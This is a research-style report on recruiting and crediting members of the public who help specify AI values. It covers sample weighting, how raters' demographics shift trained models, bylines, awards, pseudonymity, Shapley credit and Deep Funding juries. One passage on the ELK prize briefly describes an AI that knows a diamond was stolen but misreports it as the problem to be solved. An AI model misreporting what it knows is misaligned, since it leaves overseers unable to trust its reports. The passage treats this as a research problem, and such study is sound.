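A quota fixes how many people organisers recruit from each group. Afterwards, organisers can reweight the answers, counting those from under-represented groups for more and those from over-represented groups for less. Either method can correct a skew they have measured, provided they know the right proportions and have at least a few people in every group.

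Traits outside the quotas can remain badly skewed. The *Chain of Alignment* sample matched US adults reasonably well on gender, age and political party, but it was 69% white (versus 58% of the public), 6% Hispanic (versus 19%) and 31% Protestant (versus 46%). Participants were also more optimistic about AI than the public, a trait the census does not measure. That difference is probably the most worrying one for a project about how AI should behave.

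Adding more traits soon produces groups with nobody in them. Kirk and colleagues tried to bring their US and British samples closer to the census by setting a target number of people for each combination of age, gender and ethnicity. One target, for Black women aged 18 to 24, was 0.83 of a person. There were no Asian women aged 45 to 54, and weighting cannot correct for a group with no members. Rebalancing shrank the British sample from 283 eligible people to 243 and the American one from 297 to 230. It improved the match on the measured traits, but Kirk and colleagues point out that a smaller sample represents people less well on everything else.

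There is also a problem that remains even when every group has plenty of people. To see how it works, take a prompt that Zhang and colleagues use, "I'm struggling with a loss", to which some people would like a religious answer and others a secular one. In an invented country, half the adults are under 40. The religious answer appeals to 40% of younger adults and 60% of older ones, so the true figure for the country is 50%. A paid online study recruits 100 people, most of them young. Its participants are also less religious than other people of their own age:

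| Age group | Share of country | People in study | Prefer religious answer, in country | Prefer religious answer, in study | Weight per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 50% | 80 | 40% | 24 of 80 (30%) | 0.625 |
| 40 and over | 50% | 20 | 60% | 9 of 20 (45%) | 2.5 |

Without weights, 33 of the 100 participants prefer the religious answer. Each weight is the group's share of the country divided by its share of the study, so the reweighted result is

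24 × 0.625 + 9 × 2.5 = 37.5%.

Weighting corrects the age mix, but the result is still 12.5 points too low. A quota of 50 younger and 50 older people would, on average, have given the same 37.5%, because it would have recruited the same unusually secular kind of person. The quota sample's estimate would have been more precise, though, because the unequal weights make these 100 answers only about as informative as 64 equally weighted ones.

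Reweighting can even make the result worse. Suppose the younger participants are typical of their age group, so 32 of the 80 prefer the religious answer, but only 4 of the 20 older participants do. The raw figure is 36%. Reweighting lowers it to 30%, further from the true 50%, because it gives more influence to the older participants, who are the least typical people in the study.

Organisers could also ask about religion and weight the answers by it. This would help if they knew the national figures, but religious people who do paid studies might still differ from religious people who don't. A better check is to vary the fee. If more people prefer the religious answer as the fee rises, the lower-paid study missed people with different values, whatever its age mix.

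### Does the make-up of the crowd change the model?

Differences between contributors matter only if they carry over into the trained model. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* by training separate models on different groups' ratings. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through Prolific. Each person read five answers to prompts about gender and rated each one on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness, which gave 27,375 ratings. The answers came from a model without safety filtering, so many were likely to be offensive.

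The groups did rate the answers differently. Men rated them 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them about 27% more emotionally aware than liberals, and Black participants 44% more than white participants. (These figures come from a regression on ranked categories, so they probably describe odds rather than distances along the five-point scale.)

Ali and colleagues then trained models on equal numbers of ratings from two contrasting groups, such as women and men, and repeated the experiment with seven base models. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the results. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity on the study's scale than models trained on men's ratings. For emotional awareness, models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher than models trained on conservatives' ratings, and models trained on white participants' ratings scored 0.046 higher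 than models trained on Black participants' ratings.

So the crowd did change the models, though not by much. The results don't show that some groups give better feedback than others, because a higher score means only that a model came closer to GPT-4o-mini's standard of emotional awareness. Black participants might well have preferred the model trained on their own ratings, but they weren't asked. Members of the same group also disagreed a great deal. Agreement about toxicity within each group was between 0.33 and 0.44, on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Gender and politics are therefore rather weak predictors of how someone will rate an answer, which is another reason not to expect too much from demographic quotas.

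The way the researchers combined ratings had a larger effect than who supplied them. People disagreed in about 85% of cases, and Ali and colleagues compared five ways of handling this:

| What the model learned from | Reduction in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every rating | 0.242 |
| The average rating | 0.229 |
| The majority's rating | 0.158 |
| One rater's answer | 0.146 |
| Only answers on which everyone agreed | 0.039 |

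Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 53% more than a majority vote did. The gap between those two methods, 0.084, is more than twice the gap between training on women's and men's ratings. Ali and colleagues take this as evidence that disagreement carries useful information. That seems right, but averaging did nearly as well, even though it also turns several opinions into one number. Majority voting may do worse because it loses the strength of people's objections, which an average partly keeps, rather than the minority view as such. Requiring full agreement probably did poorly because throwing out every disputed answer leaves very little to train on.

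Kirk and colleagues used real ratings from PRISM to simulate how the choice of participants affects who benefits. They repeatedly drew groups of participants, let each group pick the model it rated highest on average, and measured how well that model suited everyone else. The groups chose between finished models, and no new ones were trained. Groups of ten made poor choices more often than groups of 100. In the US sample, groups of men chose worse for the population as a whole than mixed groups did. Groups of 100 white people seemed to choose slightly better for the population as a whole than representative groups of the same size, but worse for people who were not white, which an organiser who looked only at the average would miss.

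Even a representative crowd can choose only from the answers it is shown. Zhang and colleagues paid for a separate survey of 15,000 people, nationally representative in each of the same five countries, and found that values varied widely within each. They then gave the same prompts to 21 leading models of the time, whose answers in English clustered around secular values and self-expression and matched only 41% of people's preferences. In sets of four answers from the same model, at least one reflected traditional values only 15% of the time. A religious contributor could earn $90 an hour and fill the right quota, yet still have to choose between four secular answers to "I'm struggling with a loss".

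Zhang and colleagues raised the share of sets with a traditional answer to 60% simply by asking a single model to write four answers that "represent diverse values". Models trained on these sets could learn traditional or secular preferences, which models trained on the earlier sets had largely failed to do. An AI judge supplied the preferences, so the experiment shows what a model can learn from more varied answers, regardless of who chooses among them.

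## What do bylines, awards and prizes do to contributions?

A byline costs an organiser almost nothing, and some contributors would rather have one than a small fee. Like pay, bylines affect who contributes as well as what they do. A doctoral student who needs publications might spend weeks on a dataset to get a byline, but a retired nurse with firm views on how chatbots should talk about dying would have no use for one.

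Nobody seems to have tested authorship as a reward for proposing AI rules. The closest evidence comes from volunteers on Wikipedia and Community Notes, and from open data projects, whose organisers needed a lot of work from strangers and had little money to offer.

### Points towards a byline

*SEACrowd* (2024) describes a project that gathered datasets in South-East Asian languages and made anyone with 20 points a co-author. Contributors could earn points by describing an existing dataset in a datasheet, writing code to load a dataset in a standard format, releasing their own private data, or reviewing other people's work.

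| Contribution | Points each | Number needed for a byline |
|---|---|---|
| Datasheet, text in a well-resourced language | 2 | 10 |
| Datasheet, speech in one of the rarest languages | 5 | 4 |
| Code to load a dataset | 3 | 7 |
| Code to load a difficult dataset | up to 6 | 4 |
| Release of a high-quality private dataset | up to 10 | 2 |
| Review of a datasheet for private data | 0.5 | 40 |

Points went to work that reviewers had accepted, and the scarcest kinds earned the most. *NusaCrowd* (2022), an earlier Indonesian project, set its threshold at 10 points and gave similar bonuses: two extra points for data in Sundanese, Javanese or Minangkabau, three for any other local language, and two for tasks that few datasets covered.

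Other projects have simpler rules for authorship. *BigBIO* (2022), a biomedical collection, required code for three datasets that passed its quality checks. *Crowdsource, Crawl, or Generate?* (2025), which collected images from South-East Asia, required 200 points and gave two for each image from Indonesia, Singapore or the Philippines, so 100 such images were enough. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a set of very hard questions for AI models, offered co-authorship for a single accepted question. *GameAnything* (2026), a test of whether AI agents can build games, does not pay contributors. It thanks them by name after five accepted tasks and invites them onto the author list after ten, provided they have also helped to build a complete new game.

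BIG-bench, a collection of tests for language models, had 450 authors for 204 tasks, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026). Readers can learn little from such a long list about what each author did, but the order of the names can help. Humanity's Last Exam ranks its contributors by how many of their questions it accepted, and *ASI-Bench* (2026), a set of 60 research tasks from 21 people, mostly does the same. Ranking also gives people a reason to keep contributing after they have earned a byline.

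### What a threshold rewards

Someone with 18 SEACrowd points had a strong reason to write one more datasheet. But a contributor who knew of only one speech dataset in a very rare language, and had no time to look for others, would have earned five points and no byline, even though that dataset might have been the most useful submission.

A similar threshold for AI rules would favour uncontroversial proposals. Suppose a project names anyone who has ten rules accepted, and reviewers accept 80% of uncontroversial rules but only 20% of disputed ones. A contributor would need to write about 13 uncontroversial rules to be named, or 50 disputed ones. The organisers would have to count each accepted disputed rule four times to make the two kinds equally rewarding to write.

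Bonuses like SEACrowd's would be hard to copy for work on AI values. Organisers can look up how little data exists in Minangkabau, and a speaker of the language can check whether a dataset is real. But if organisers paid extra for rare opinions, people could earn the bonus by claiming opinions they don't hold.

Aya, a volunteer project that collected prompts and answers for training multilingual chatbots, mostly rewarded volume. *Aya Dataset* (2024) has 33 authors, while 2,997 people registered on the project's website. Contributors could earn two leaderboard points for writing a new prompt and answer, and up to three for rating and editing an existing pair. According to Aya's *start now* page, anyone who submitted 500 entries also won merchandise. The organisers couldn't deliver gifts to volunteers in Somalia, Yemen or Palestine, and posting one T-shirt to Palestine would have cost about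 $294. Organisers also thanked people publicly. Aya's *Language Ambassador Guide* suggests congratulating a contributor on reaching 332 entries and asking whether she can make 500 by the end of next week.

One person made 3,684 contributions in three languages without ever understanding the format. They used part of a text as the prompt and the rest as the answer, with no instruction for the model. Aya partly addressed this with a quality score, based on other contributors' ratings, that appeared on the same leaderboard. But raters tended to approve longer entries (the correlation was 0.27), so a contributor who wanted a better score had some reason to write at length.

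A few very active people supplied most of Aya's data. In some languages one or two contributors dominated, and *Aya Dataset* warns that the data for such a language may represent one contributor's opinions or priorities. The release excluded languages with fewer than 50 contributions, so someone who wrote 49 entries in a language nobody else worked on would have had none of them included.

Leaderboards can also put people off. *When Scientists Become Social Scientists* (2018) describes a citizen-science project that ranked volunteers by how many items they classified. The team believed that some volunteers were putting speed before care, and suspected a few of running bots that classified at random. Other volunteers found the leaderboard demoralising, and many had no interest in it. The team dropped it. This is one team's reading of its own volunteers, not an experiment, but a leaderboard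 that counts only volume gives careful people little reason to stay.

*Building Better* (2024) surveyed 81 researchers who work on languages with little digital data, and more than 67% said they had gone without proper credit at least once. People with a grievance may have been more likely to answer, so the true rate could be lower. Some respondents had been offered company merchandise for months of work, and junior researchers had been told that joining a volunteer community was prestigious and would look good on a CV. Others saw prominent colleagues take first authorship despite contributing little. *Building Better* recommends settling authorship before the work starts and telling annotators how they could become co-authors, for instance by explaining examples or analysing a model's errors in their language.

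Annotators who explained their choices would also help a value project more than those who only picked the better answer. But explaining would take more work, so people with jobs and children would find it harder to earn a byline that way.

### Who is named in an AI constitution?

People who write AI constitutions for a living get much clearer credit than members of the public who contribute to them. *Claude's constitution* states that Amanda Askell wrote most of the text, Joe Carlsmith wrote significant parts of many sections, and Chris Olah, Jared Kaplan and Holden Karnofsky made significant contributions, and that "several Claude models" also contributed. Anyone who objects to a passage therefore knows whom to argue with. Willison notes in *Claude's new constitution* that the acknowledgements also list outside reviewers.

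The contributors to Anthropic's earlier public constitution were anonymous. OpenAI said in February 2025 that early insights from its pilot studies had "directly informed some modifications" to the Model Spec, but it named neither the modifications nor any of the participants.

Anthropic released Claude's constitution under CC0, a Creative Commons dedication to the public domain, and OpenAI did the same with the Model Spec. CC0 lets anyone copy, change or sell a text without asking permission or naming its authors. If another developer borrows a paragraph of Claude's constitution, it doesn't have to credit Askell. The names stay on Anthropic's own copy, and by custom a scholar who quoted the document would still be expected to cite it.

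GameAnything releases accepted tasks under a different licence, CC BY 4.0, which requires anyone who reuses a task to credit the name its contributor chose. That works when each task has one author, but it would be awkward for Anthropic's public constitution, where a merged principle could have several authors, none of whom wrote the final wording. CC0 requires no credit, so it avoids this problem and makes good rules easier to spread, though it suits contributors who want recognition less well than those who want influence.

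### What awards do to volunteers

Wikipedia provides the best experimental evidence on recognition, because its editors give one another awards that carry no money. *Experimental Study of Informal Rewards in Peer Production* (Restivo and van de Rijt, 2012) sampled 200 editors from the site's most productive 1%. None had received a "barnstar", a badge that any editor can post on another's page. The researchers gave barnstars to a random half. Over the next 90 days, those editors were 60% more productive than the other half and about six times as likely to receive a barnstar from someone else.

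In *No Praise without Effort* (2014), the same researchers later tried barnstars on less productive editors and found no clear gain. In *Fostering Public Good Contributions with Symbolic Awards* (2017), Gallus studied 4,007 new editors of the German-language Wikipedia and gave a randomly chosen group of them an award for new contributors. The award made them about 20% more likely to be active the following month, and some of the effect lasted a year. Most of them edited under pseudonyms, so the award can't have done much for their careers.

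More activity isn't always good for a value project, because it can concentrate influence in a few people. Suppose ten very active people write 50 of a project's 100 rules, and an award makes them 60% more productive. They now write 80 of 130 rules, so their share rises from 50% to about 62%. An award that keeps newcomers from leaving is more likely to spread influence, provided the newcomers are not all alike.

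The researchers also gave these awards at random and without warning, so editors couldn't win one by changing what they wrote. A value project that announced an award for the best rule of the month would create a different incentive, because contributors would start to wonder what the organisers meant by "best". Surprise awards for taking part avoid this, at least until people come to expect them.

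### When judges pick the winner

Prizes combine recognition with money, and entrants know about them in advance. In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, offered between $5,000 and $50,000 for ideas about "eliciting latent knowledge" (ELK), the problem of training an AI to report what it knows even when people can't check. In the centre's example, an AI guards a diamond. A thief takes the diamond and tampers with the camera, so the screen still shows it in place, but the AI knows it is gone. According to *ELK prize results* (2022), the centre received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000 in total, made up of 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and $1,000 each for another 24 entries.

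The entrants proposed training methods and did not have to say how an AI should behave when values conflict, so this is only a comparable case. The centre's researchers picked the winners using a fairly definite test. They looked for a counterexample, a plausible story in which the proposed method would still produce an AI that misreports what it knows. An entrant who disagreed with a counterexample could say why. The researchers still had to judge which stories were plausible and which ideas were promising, and other experts might have chosen differently.

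Judges' taste would matter more in a contest for AI rules, because judges who share a moral rule's values are less likely to find its counterexamples damaging. Suppose an entrant thinks her favourite rule on assisted dying has a 2% chance of winning $10,000 from a particular panel, while a rule she considers second-rate has a 10% chance. Her expected winnings are $200 for entering the first and $1,000 for entering the second. If most entrants reason like this, the organisers will receive many proposals that match the judges' views and may mistake this for public agreement.

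Organisers could appoint several judges who are known to disagree and give each of them a prize to award alone. Entrants with unusual views would then have at least one judge worth writing for, although they would still be tailoring their entries to a judge's taste. Scoring entries automatically, for example by how well a model predicts people's judgments, replaces the panel's taste with the taste of the people whose judgments are predicted.

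### Named or anonymous?

Knowing who made a proposal helps readers judge it. If someone proposes that chatbots should recommend medication more readily, it matters whether they work for a drug company. Attaching a name also makes it riskier to propose something careless or malicious, but it can make sensible proposals risky too. A teacher in a country that punishes homosexuality might want chatbots to give gay teenagers honest advice, but it would be unwise for them to sign a public statement saying so.

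Birdwatch, the pilot version of Community Notes, showed contributors' Twitter usernames on their notes until Twitter introduced aliases in November 2021. According to a news report reposted by the Social Science Research Council (2021), the company said that contributors had "overwhelmingly voiced a preference for contributing under aliases", and that this preference was strongest among women and Black contributors. Popular Science's *Twitter's fledgling misinformation tool is adding aliases* (2021) adds that prospective participants had told the company the same. If so, a rule requiring real names would probably have driven away women and Black contributors at a higher rate than others, and changed whose judgments the system collected.

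Engadget's *Twitter adds aliases to protect contributors to its Birdwatch fact check program* (2021) reports that Twitter also hoped aliases would lead people to judge notes by their content rather than by who wrote them. Citing recent research, the company said aliases might also make people feel freer to cross partisan lines or criticise their own side. These effects are plausible, but Twitter did not report measuring them in Birdwatch.

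On its *Community Notes* page, updated in September 2026, Meta gives similar reasons for leaving authors' names off notes on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. It wants contributors to feel comfortable writing and others to rate notes on their content and helpfulness. *Beyond Community Notes* (Lloyd, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compared the systems run by X, Meta, TikTok and YouTube and found that none shows a note author's real identity on the post.

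A project can hide contributors' names from the people who rate contributions, from the public, or from both. Raters who don't know who wrote a contribution find it harder to reward friends or punish opponents. Keeping names from the public protects the contributors. A project that publishes no names can still check privately that each contributor is a real person, roughly as paid survey panels already do.

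### Credit without exposure

Pseudonyms are the most common compromise. When Twitter introduced aliases, it gave each one a public profile showing the person's past notes and their ratings, so that anonymity would not come "at the expense of accountability". Meta says it may add profiles and unique display names. Gallus's experiment suggests that recognition can motivate people even when it goes to a pseudonym. GameAnything will thank contributors by nickname.

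A pseudonym protects people less as the record attached to it grows. Twitter moved contributors' old notes under their new aliases, and warned that anyone who remembered the earlier notes might work out who was who. It let people ask for their past contributions to be deleted. The danger is greater for value judgments. A profile of one person's views on abortion, religion, immigration and policing would be sensitive even without a name, and a few details about a job or home town could identify the person. Contributors could use a new pseudonym for each topic, but then nobody could see that they had been reliable elsewhere. A pseudonym's record can also bring privileges, which gives people another reason to protect it.

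Delayed naming lets people decide whether to be named once they know what happened to their contribution. Humanity's Last Exam did something similar by offering co-authorship to everyone with an accepted question, and many chose to remain anonymous. They turned down credit they had worked for, which suggests that organisers shouldn't assume everyone wants a byline. A value project could give each contributor a private code when they submit a rule, which they could use to claim it later if they wanted.

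If contributors can decide later whether to be named, they are more likely to claim rules that turned out to be popular, so the published names would make contributors look more conventional than they were. Anyone who wants to question an author would also have to wait, possibly until a model is already using the rule. To disclose conflicts of interest, organisers could collect declarations at the start and publish them without names, for instance "proposed by someone who works for a drug company".

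Credit can also go to a group. *BLOOM* (2022), which describes a multilingual language model built by a large collaboration, groups its authors by the work they did, such as data, evaluation or organisation. Most categories list names alphabetically, so the reader learns what kind of work each person did but not how much, and nobody gains by competing for a higher place. Anthropic could have gone further in its public constitution by noting beside the disability principle that the principle combined several contributed statements, without identifying who wrote them.

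A named organisation can take responsibility for a contribution when its members can't safely do so. If a disability charity submitted an accessibility rule, it could explain the rule to journalists and press the developer about it while the members who drafted it stayed anonymous. But the rule would carry the charity's name even if some members disagreed with it, and people who belong to no organisation would have nobody to sign for them.

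## Can each contributor's share in the result be measured?

A byline shows that someone took part, but not how much difference they made. If organisers could measure that, they could use it to divide a prize fund, or the continuing share of proceeds that supporters of "data as labour" want contributors to receive. No project that specifies AI values seems to have paid people this way. The evidence comes instead from worked examples, simulations, laboratory tests and a scheme for funding open-source software.

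### Two ways to calculate credit

The simplest measure is leave-one-out credit, which is the worth of the result with everyone's contributions minus its worth without one person's. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes applying this to a trained model by removing one training example, training the model again, and seeing how its behaviour changes.

Removing a person's contribution to see how much the result changes is a poor measure of their share when contributions overlap. If three people propose the same good rule, removing any one of them changes nothing, so all three get zero credit even though the rule came entirely from them.

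The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, deals with this by imagining that contributors join one at a time. It takes the amount by which the result improves or worsens when a person joins, and averages that over every possible order of joining. The three people with the same rule would get a third of the credit each, because each of them comes first in a third of the orders. For contributor i out of n, the formula is

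credit of i = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every group S that doesn't include i, |S| is the number of people in the group, and v(S) is the worth of the result the group would produce. The first bracket is the fraction of joining orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. The credits always add up to the worth of the full group's result, so organisers can use them to divide a fixed amount.

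Exact calculation is infeasible for most projects because each extra contributor doubles the number of groups. Ten people can form 1,024 groups, and twenty can form more than a million. For the 1,002 participants in Anthropic's public constitution, the number of groups has 302 digits, and measuring each group's worth would require training and testing a separate model. Leave-one-out credit needs only one extra training run per person, but few developers would want to train a chatbot another 1,002 times to assign credit. In practice, researchers estimate both measures.

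### The target decides who earns credit

Defining v, the worth of a result, is harder. Suppose 0 means that a chatbot should always give both sides of a political question, and 1 means that it should argue for whichever side the user wants. A and B choose 0, C chooses 1, and the project averages their positions. A group's worth is 1 minus the distance between its average and a target, and an empty group is worth 0.

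A developer that wants a balanced chatbot sets the target at 0. There are six orders in which the three could join:

| Order | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 1 | 0 | −1/3 |
| A, C, B | 1 | 1/6 | −1/2 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 1 | −1/3 |
| B, C, A | 1/6 | 1 | −1/2 |
| C, A, B | 1/2 | 1/6 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 1/6 | 1/2 | 0 |
| **Average** | **17/36** | **17/36** | **−10/36** |

In the top row, A arrives first and hits the target exactly, which is worth 1. B agrees with A, so B adds nothing. C then moves the average from 0 to 1/3, which lowers the average's worth by 1/3.

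Another developer sells a tool for writing campaign speeches and sets the target at 1. It collects exactly the same three answers, but the credits are now very different:

| Target | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17/36 | 17/36 | −10/36 |
| 1/3 (the three people's own average) | 13/36 | 13/36 | 10/36 |
| 1 | −5/36 | −5/36 | 22/36 |

Leave-one-out credit has the same weakness. It gives C −1/3 when the target is 0 and +1/3 when the target is 1. The middle row is more favorable to C, but using it assumes that averaging was the right way to settle the disagreement.

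A project on values usually has no answer key to use as the target. If the organisers choose a target, they have already answered the question they were asking people, and the credits mostly measure agreement with the organisers. Under these credits, C would owe 10/36 of the prize fund. The organisers could hardly collect that, so C would probably get nothing, and could earn a third of the fund by claiming to agree with A and B.

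Li and colleagues found the same dependence in trained models. They used an image classifier simple enough that influence could be calculated exactly, so estimation error couldn't explain any differences. The ranking of training examples still changed when they measured a different aspect of its behaviour. They also trained a language model on science questions, some with wrong answers and others with explanations that belonged to different questions. Scores based on the model's final answer were good at finding the wrong answers. Scores based on its explanation mostly missed those, but were better at finding the mismatched explanations.

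### A tournament with one judge

*Crowd-SFT* (Sotiropoulos, Thottungal Valapu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a points system as a substitute for Shapley values that takes less computation. It's designed for supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers. In each round, users are divided into groups, and each group trains its own copy of the model. The copy closest to a target becomes the starting point for the next round. With three groups, everyone in the best group gets three points, everyone in the next gets two, and everyone in the last gets one.

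Points record a user's past influence, but they also give that user more weight in later rounds. If a user at position 0 has 30 points and another at position 1 has 10, their group's weighted average is 0.25 instead of the unweighted 0.5. After 100 rounds with three groups, a user whose group always won would have 300 points, and one whose group always lost would have 100.

Sotiropoulos and colleagues tested the credit system in a simulation that trained no language model. They took people's film genre preferences from the public MovieLens dataset and treated the users and the "model" as points in a space of genres. Each group pulled the model towards its own weighted average. The "expert target" was the taste of one randomly chosen user, and the simulated expert chose the wrong group's model 5% of the time.

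The paper compares users' points with estimated Shapley values over 50 runs of the simulation for each set-up. The two were correlated, but the correlation weakened as the number of users rose from 10 to 100, under all nine combinations of grouping and scoring methods. A likely reason is that everyone in a group gets the same points, and one person has little effect on the average of a large group. Having more groups strengthened the correlation, but not enough to make up for having more users. The paper's reported improvement of up to 55% over ordinary training comes from a separate experiment on making a model's comments express particular emotions, and is not about credit.

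Grouping users at random, or mixing high and low scorers, gave points that tracked Shapley values well. Increasingly favouring high scorers when forming groups often brought the model closer to the target but made the points less accurate.

Even a perfect correlation would show only that the points accurately measure how much someone helped satisfy one randomly chosen film fan. In a real project, somebody would have to choose whose taste to satisfy. Sotiropoulos and colleagues also assume that users are honest, and say tests with real people should come next.

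The same issue arises with the comparisons that developers use in RLHF. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) reports a method that can detect biased contributors to a reward model and guide non-experts towards experts' judgments. That is useful if the bias is, say, a habit of picking the longer answer. But it is much less clear who the experts are on a question such as whether a chatbot should discuss assisted dying.

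### Credit by jury

Deep Funding uses a jury's judgments as its target. It is not a project on AI values, but it is comparable: it divides money among the open-source software projects behind Ethereum, a blockchain network. *Deep Funding* (Yeung, Lesaege and Mehta) describes a graph that links each project to the projects it relies on. The weight of each link is the share of credit that goes from one project to another, and the weights under each project add up to 1. Each project also has an "originality score", the share of credit for its own work.

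Suppose a funding round has $350,000 to give away and go-ethereum, a program for running Ethereum, has a weight of 0.1. Go-ethereum is then due $35,000. If its originality score is 80%, it keeps $28,000 and passes $7,000 on to the projects it builds on.

No jury could assess thousands of links, so Deep Funding's jurors judge a sample of pairs, saying which project matters more and by how many times. Contestants then submit models that assign weights to all the projects, and the organisers favour the models whose weights best fit the jurors' answers. They call this "distilled human judgment" because they use a little human judgment to select the models that make the remaining decisions.

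Vitalik Buterin, Ethereum's co-founder, provided $200,000 for the first trial. *deepfunding jury analysis* (2025) examined 611 judgments by 51 jurors and found that pairs of jurors picked the same project 89% of the time when the projects were varied, but only 63% of the time for Ethereum's core projects, which are closer in importance. Both figures come from small samples, of 28 and 60 pairs of projects. Drips' *Ethereum Deep Funding*, the list that divides the money, gives a final count of 629 comparisons from about 40 jurors. Thirty models were entered, and the winning one was used to set the shares for 45 code repositories.

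Jurors were much worse at judging how much more one project mattered than another. Niemerg reports in *Lessons from Building Verdict* that the typical juror rated one project five times as valuable as the other, while the weights that best fitted everyone's answers implied a typical ratio of only 1.8. One juror rated Solidity, a programming language, 999 times as valuable as a tool called Remix, and Solidity received about a quarter of the funding. The juror may not have intended that, because the app didn't show how a judgment would affect the funding.

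Gasquez, a contestant, measured each juror's influence in *Model Submissions for Ethereum Deep Funding* by recalculating the weights without that juror, which is called the leave-one-out method. Dropping one juror who had made 17 of 407 comparisons changed the weights by 33.5% on average. Dropping the next most influential juror, who had made 23, changed them by only 5.5%. The first juror had given extreme answers, not better ones, so paying jurors by influence would have rewarded exaggeration.

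Gasquez also had nine language models make 612 comparisons. An entry based on these alone topped the public leaderboard for most of the contest, and adding the jurors' answers did not improve its score. By the leave-one-out measure, the jurors had contributed nothing to that entry. But the leaderboard ranked entries by how well they matched the jurors, so without jurors nobody could have known that the entry was good. People whose values a model can already predict could lose credit in the same way.

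### What happened when Deep Funding grew

The next round had $350,000 to divide among 98 repositories, according to *Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round*, its organisers' progress report. The round added a prediction market, in which traders bet on the weights that the jury's answers would produce. A project that buys its own shares to inflate its weight should lose money when the jury's answers come in. But a committee of three decides which answers have a good enough rationale to count, so it has much of the power over the weights that traders bet on.

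Niemerg's new app gave jurors AI-written summaries and a suggested answer for each comparison. For the smaller projects that each repository relies on, it pre-filled the weights and asked the repository's maintainers to correct them, and they typically changed a handful. This made the work bearable, but it also let the AI's guesses into the answers meant for judging other AI models. Anas, a contestant, treated the pre-filled weights as the best clue to the final ones because most jurors would probably edit only a few. Only about 20 jurors finished all the questions in roughly three months, and Niemerg thinks lack of motivation was a bigger obstacle than the app.

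In June 2026 the organisers published the jury's weights for 50 of the 98 repositories. In *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding*, one contestant describes copying those weights, giving the other 48 repositories almost nothing, and reaching the top of the public leaderboard with an error close to zero. The organisers had kept back other jury data for the final ranking, which was still to come when the contest closed later that month. If they had paid out by the leading entry's weights, nearly half the repositories would have received almost no money.

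Models can sometimes predict people's funding decisions without such tricks. In an earlier contest, 11 models forecast how $1.5 million in grants would be divided. *GG23 Predictive Funding Challenge Retrospective* (Mehta, 2026) reports that the best had an error of 0.016, compared with about 0.04 for random predictions. However, predicting a decision accurately doesn't show that the decision credited the people who deserved it.

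Gasquez makes this objection in a page of notes, also called *Deep Funding*, saying that the scheme has no test of whether its weights are right. The formula for combining jurors' answers strongly affects who gets paid, and under one formula a single repository got 30%, which jurors thought unreasonable. Gasquez suggests letting developers, funders and users each keep their own set of weights. A value project could do something similar by publishing each person's credit under several targets, as in the table for A, B and C. That would be more honest than publishing a single number, but the organisers would still have to decide which column to pay from.

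### Duplicates, rare views and rejected proposals

Suppose the three statements behind Anthropic's disability principle came from three people, and any one of the statements would have been enough to produce it. Each person's Shapley credit would be one third. If one of them had submitted the idea again under a second name, the credit would be split equally four ways, and that person would get half.

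Deep Funding's organisers have the same worry, which is partly why they keep asking jurors how many times more valuable one project is than another. Simpler questions could favour people who split one project into several repositories. But splitting can also backfire. The analytics site Grow the Pie had its code in three repositories, none of which qualified alone.

The credit for a rare view depends on what the organisers value. If they want as many distinct, usable ideas as possible, the only person to propose a rule gets full credit for it, while people who propose a common rule share the credit. If they want the result to match majority opinion, a rare view can have negative credit, as C's did. Credit also depends on the prompts that organisers use to test a model. A rule about polygyny in rural Senegal might completely change the answers to five prompts out of 10,000, but that would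 barely show in an average over all of them.

A rejected proposal usually gets no credit, because the result is the same without it. In Anthropic's project, roughly three-quarters of the statements would get none because moderators removed them. The people in OpenAI's survey who wanted more tailored political content would also get no credit for that request, though they did as much work as anyone else and told the company something it wanted to know.

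Deep Funding uses a model to reject some repositories. The winner of the first trial picked 80 repositories from a list of 201, and the organisers cut those to 53 by hand. Yeung and colleagues also propose paying only the 128 most important contributors to any project, who would receive everyone else's shares as well. This would spare the organisers many tiny payments, but in a project to specify AI values it would take money from people with unusual concerns and give it to people with common ones.

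### Can anyone trace a model's behaviour to a person?

Researchers can estimate an example's influence without retraining the model. Most methods compare how the example changed the model's internal numbers during training with the change that would make a particular answer more likely. If the two changes are in the same direction, the example gets a high score. These methods have improved during 2026, but they work best on the material least relevant to crediting people who help specify AI values.

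In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) taught a language model made-up facts, so they knew which documents each fact came from. With one document per fact, a well-known method called TRAK found the right one about 90% of the time. With 50 differently worded documents per fact, it found fewer than 10% of them. The figure for another method, EK-FAC, fell from 70% to 45%. Adding irrelevant documents that resembled the test questions reduced TRAK's success almost to zero.

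The useful evidence in a document was in a few words, and standard methods obscured it by averaging over the whole text. They also gave less weight to words that the model already predicted with confidence. The usual training signal for a word is multiplied by (1 − p), where p is the probability the model gives that word, so a word with a probability of 99% keeps only 1% of its signal. Yu and colleagues removed that factor and counted only the highest-scoring words in each document. Success rates rose by 35 to 72 percentage points, and in one test a method went from finding 1% of the right documents to finding all of them.

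So tracing can work despite repetition, at least for made-up facts. But these facts contained distinctive names and words, and an ordinary keyword search also did well. A contributor's preference for a balanced answer over a one-sided one contains no such distinctive name.

Tracing is harder when the link is less direct. *DataDignity* (2026) reports that a method put the right source document in its top ten about 77% of the time for plain questions, but only 14% to 22% of the time for indirect ones. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) finds that influence on style is typically spread over many training examples. A chatbot's fairness or tact is probably more like style than like a made-up fact, so it likely comes from thousands of comparisons, each with a tiny effect.

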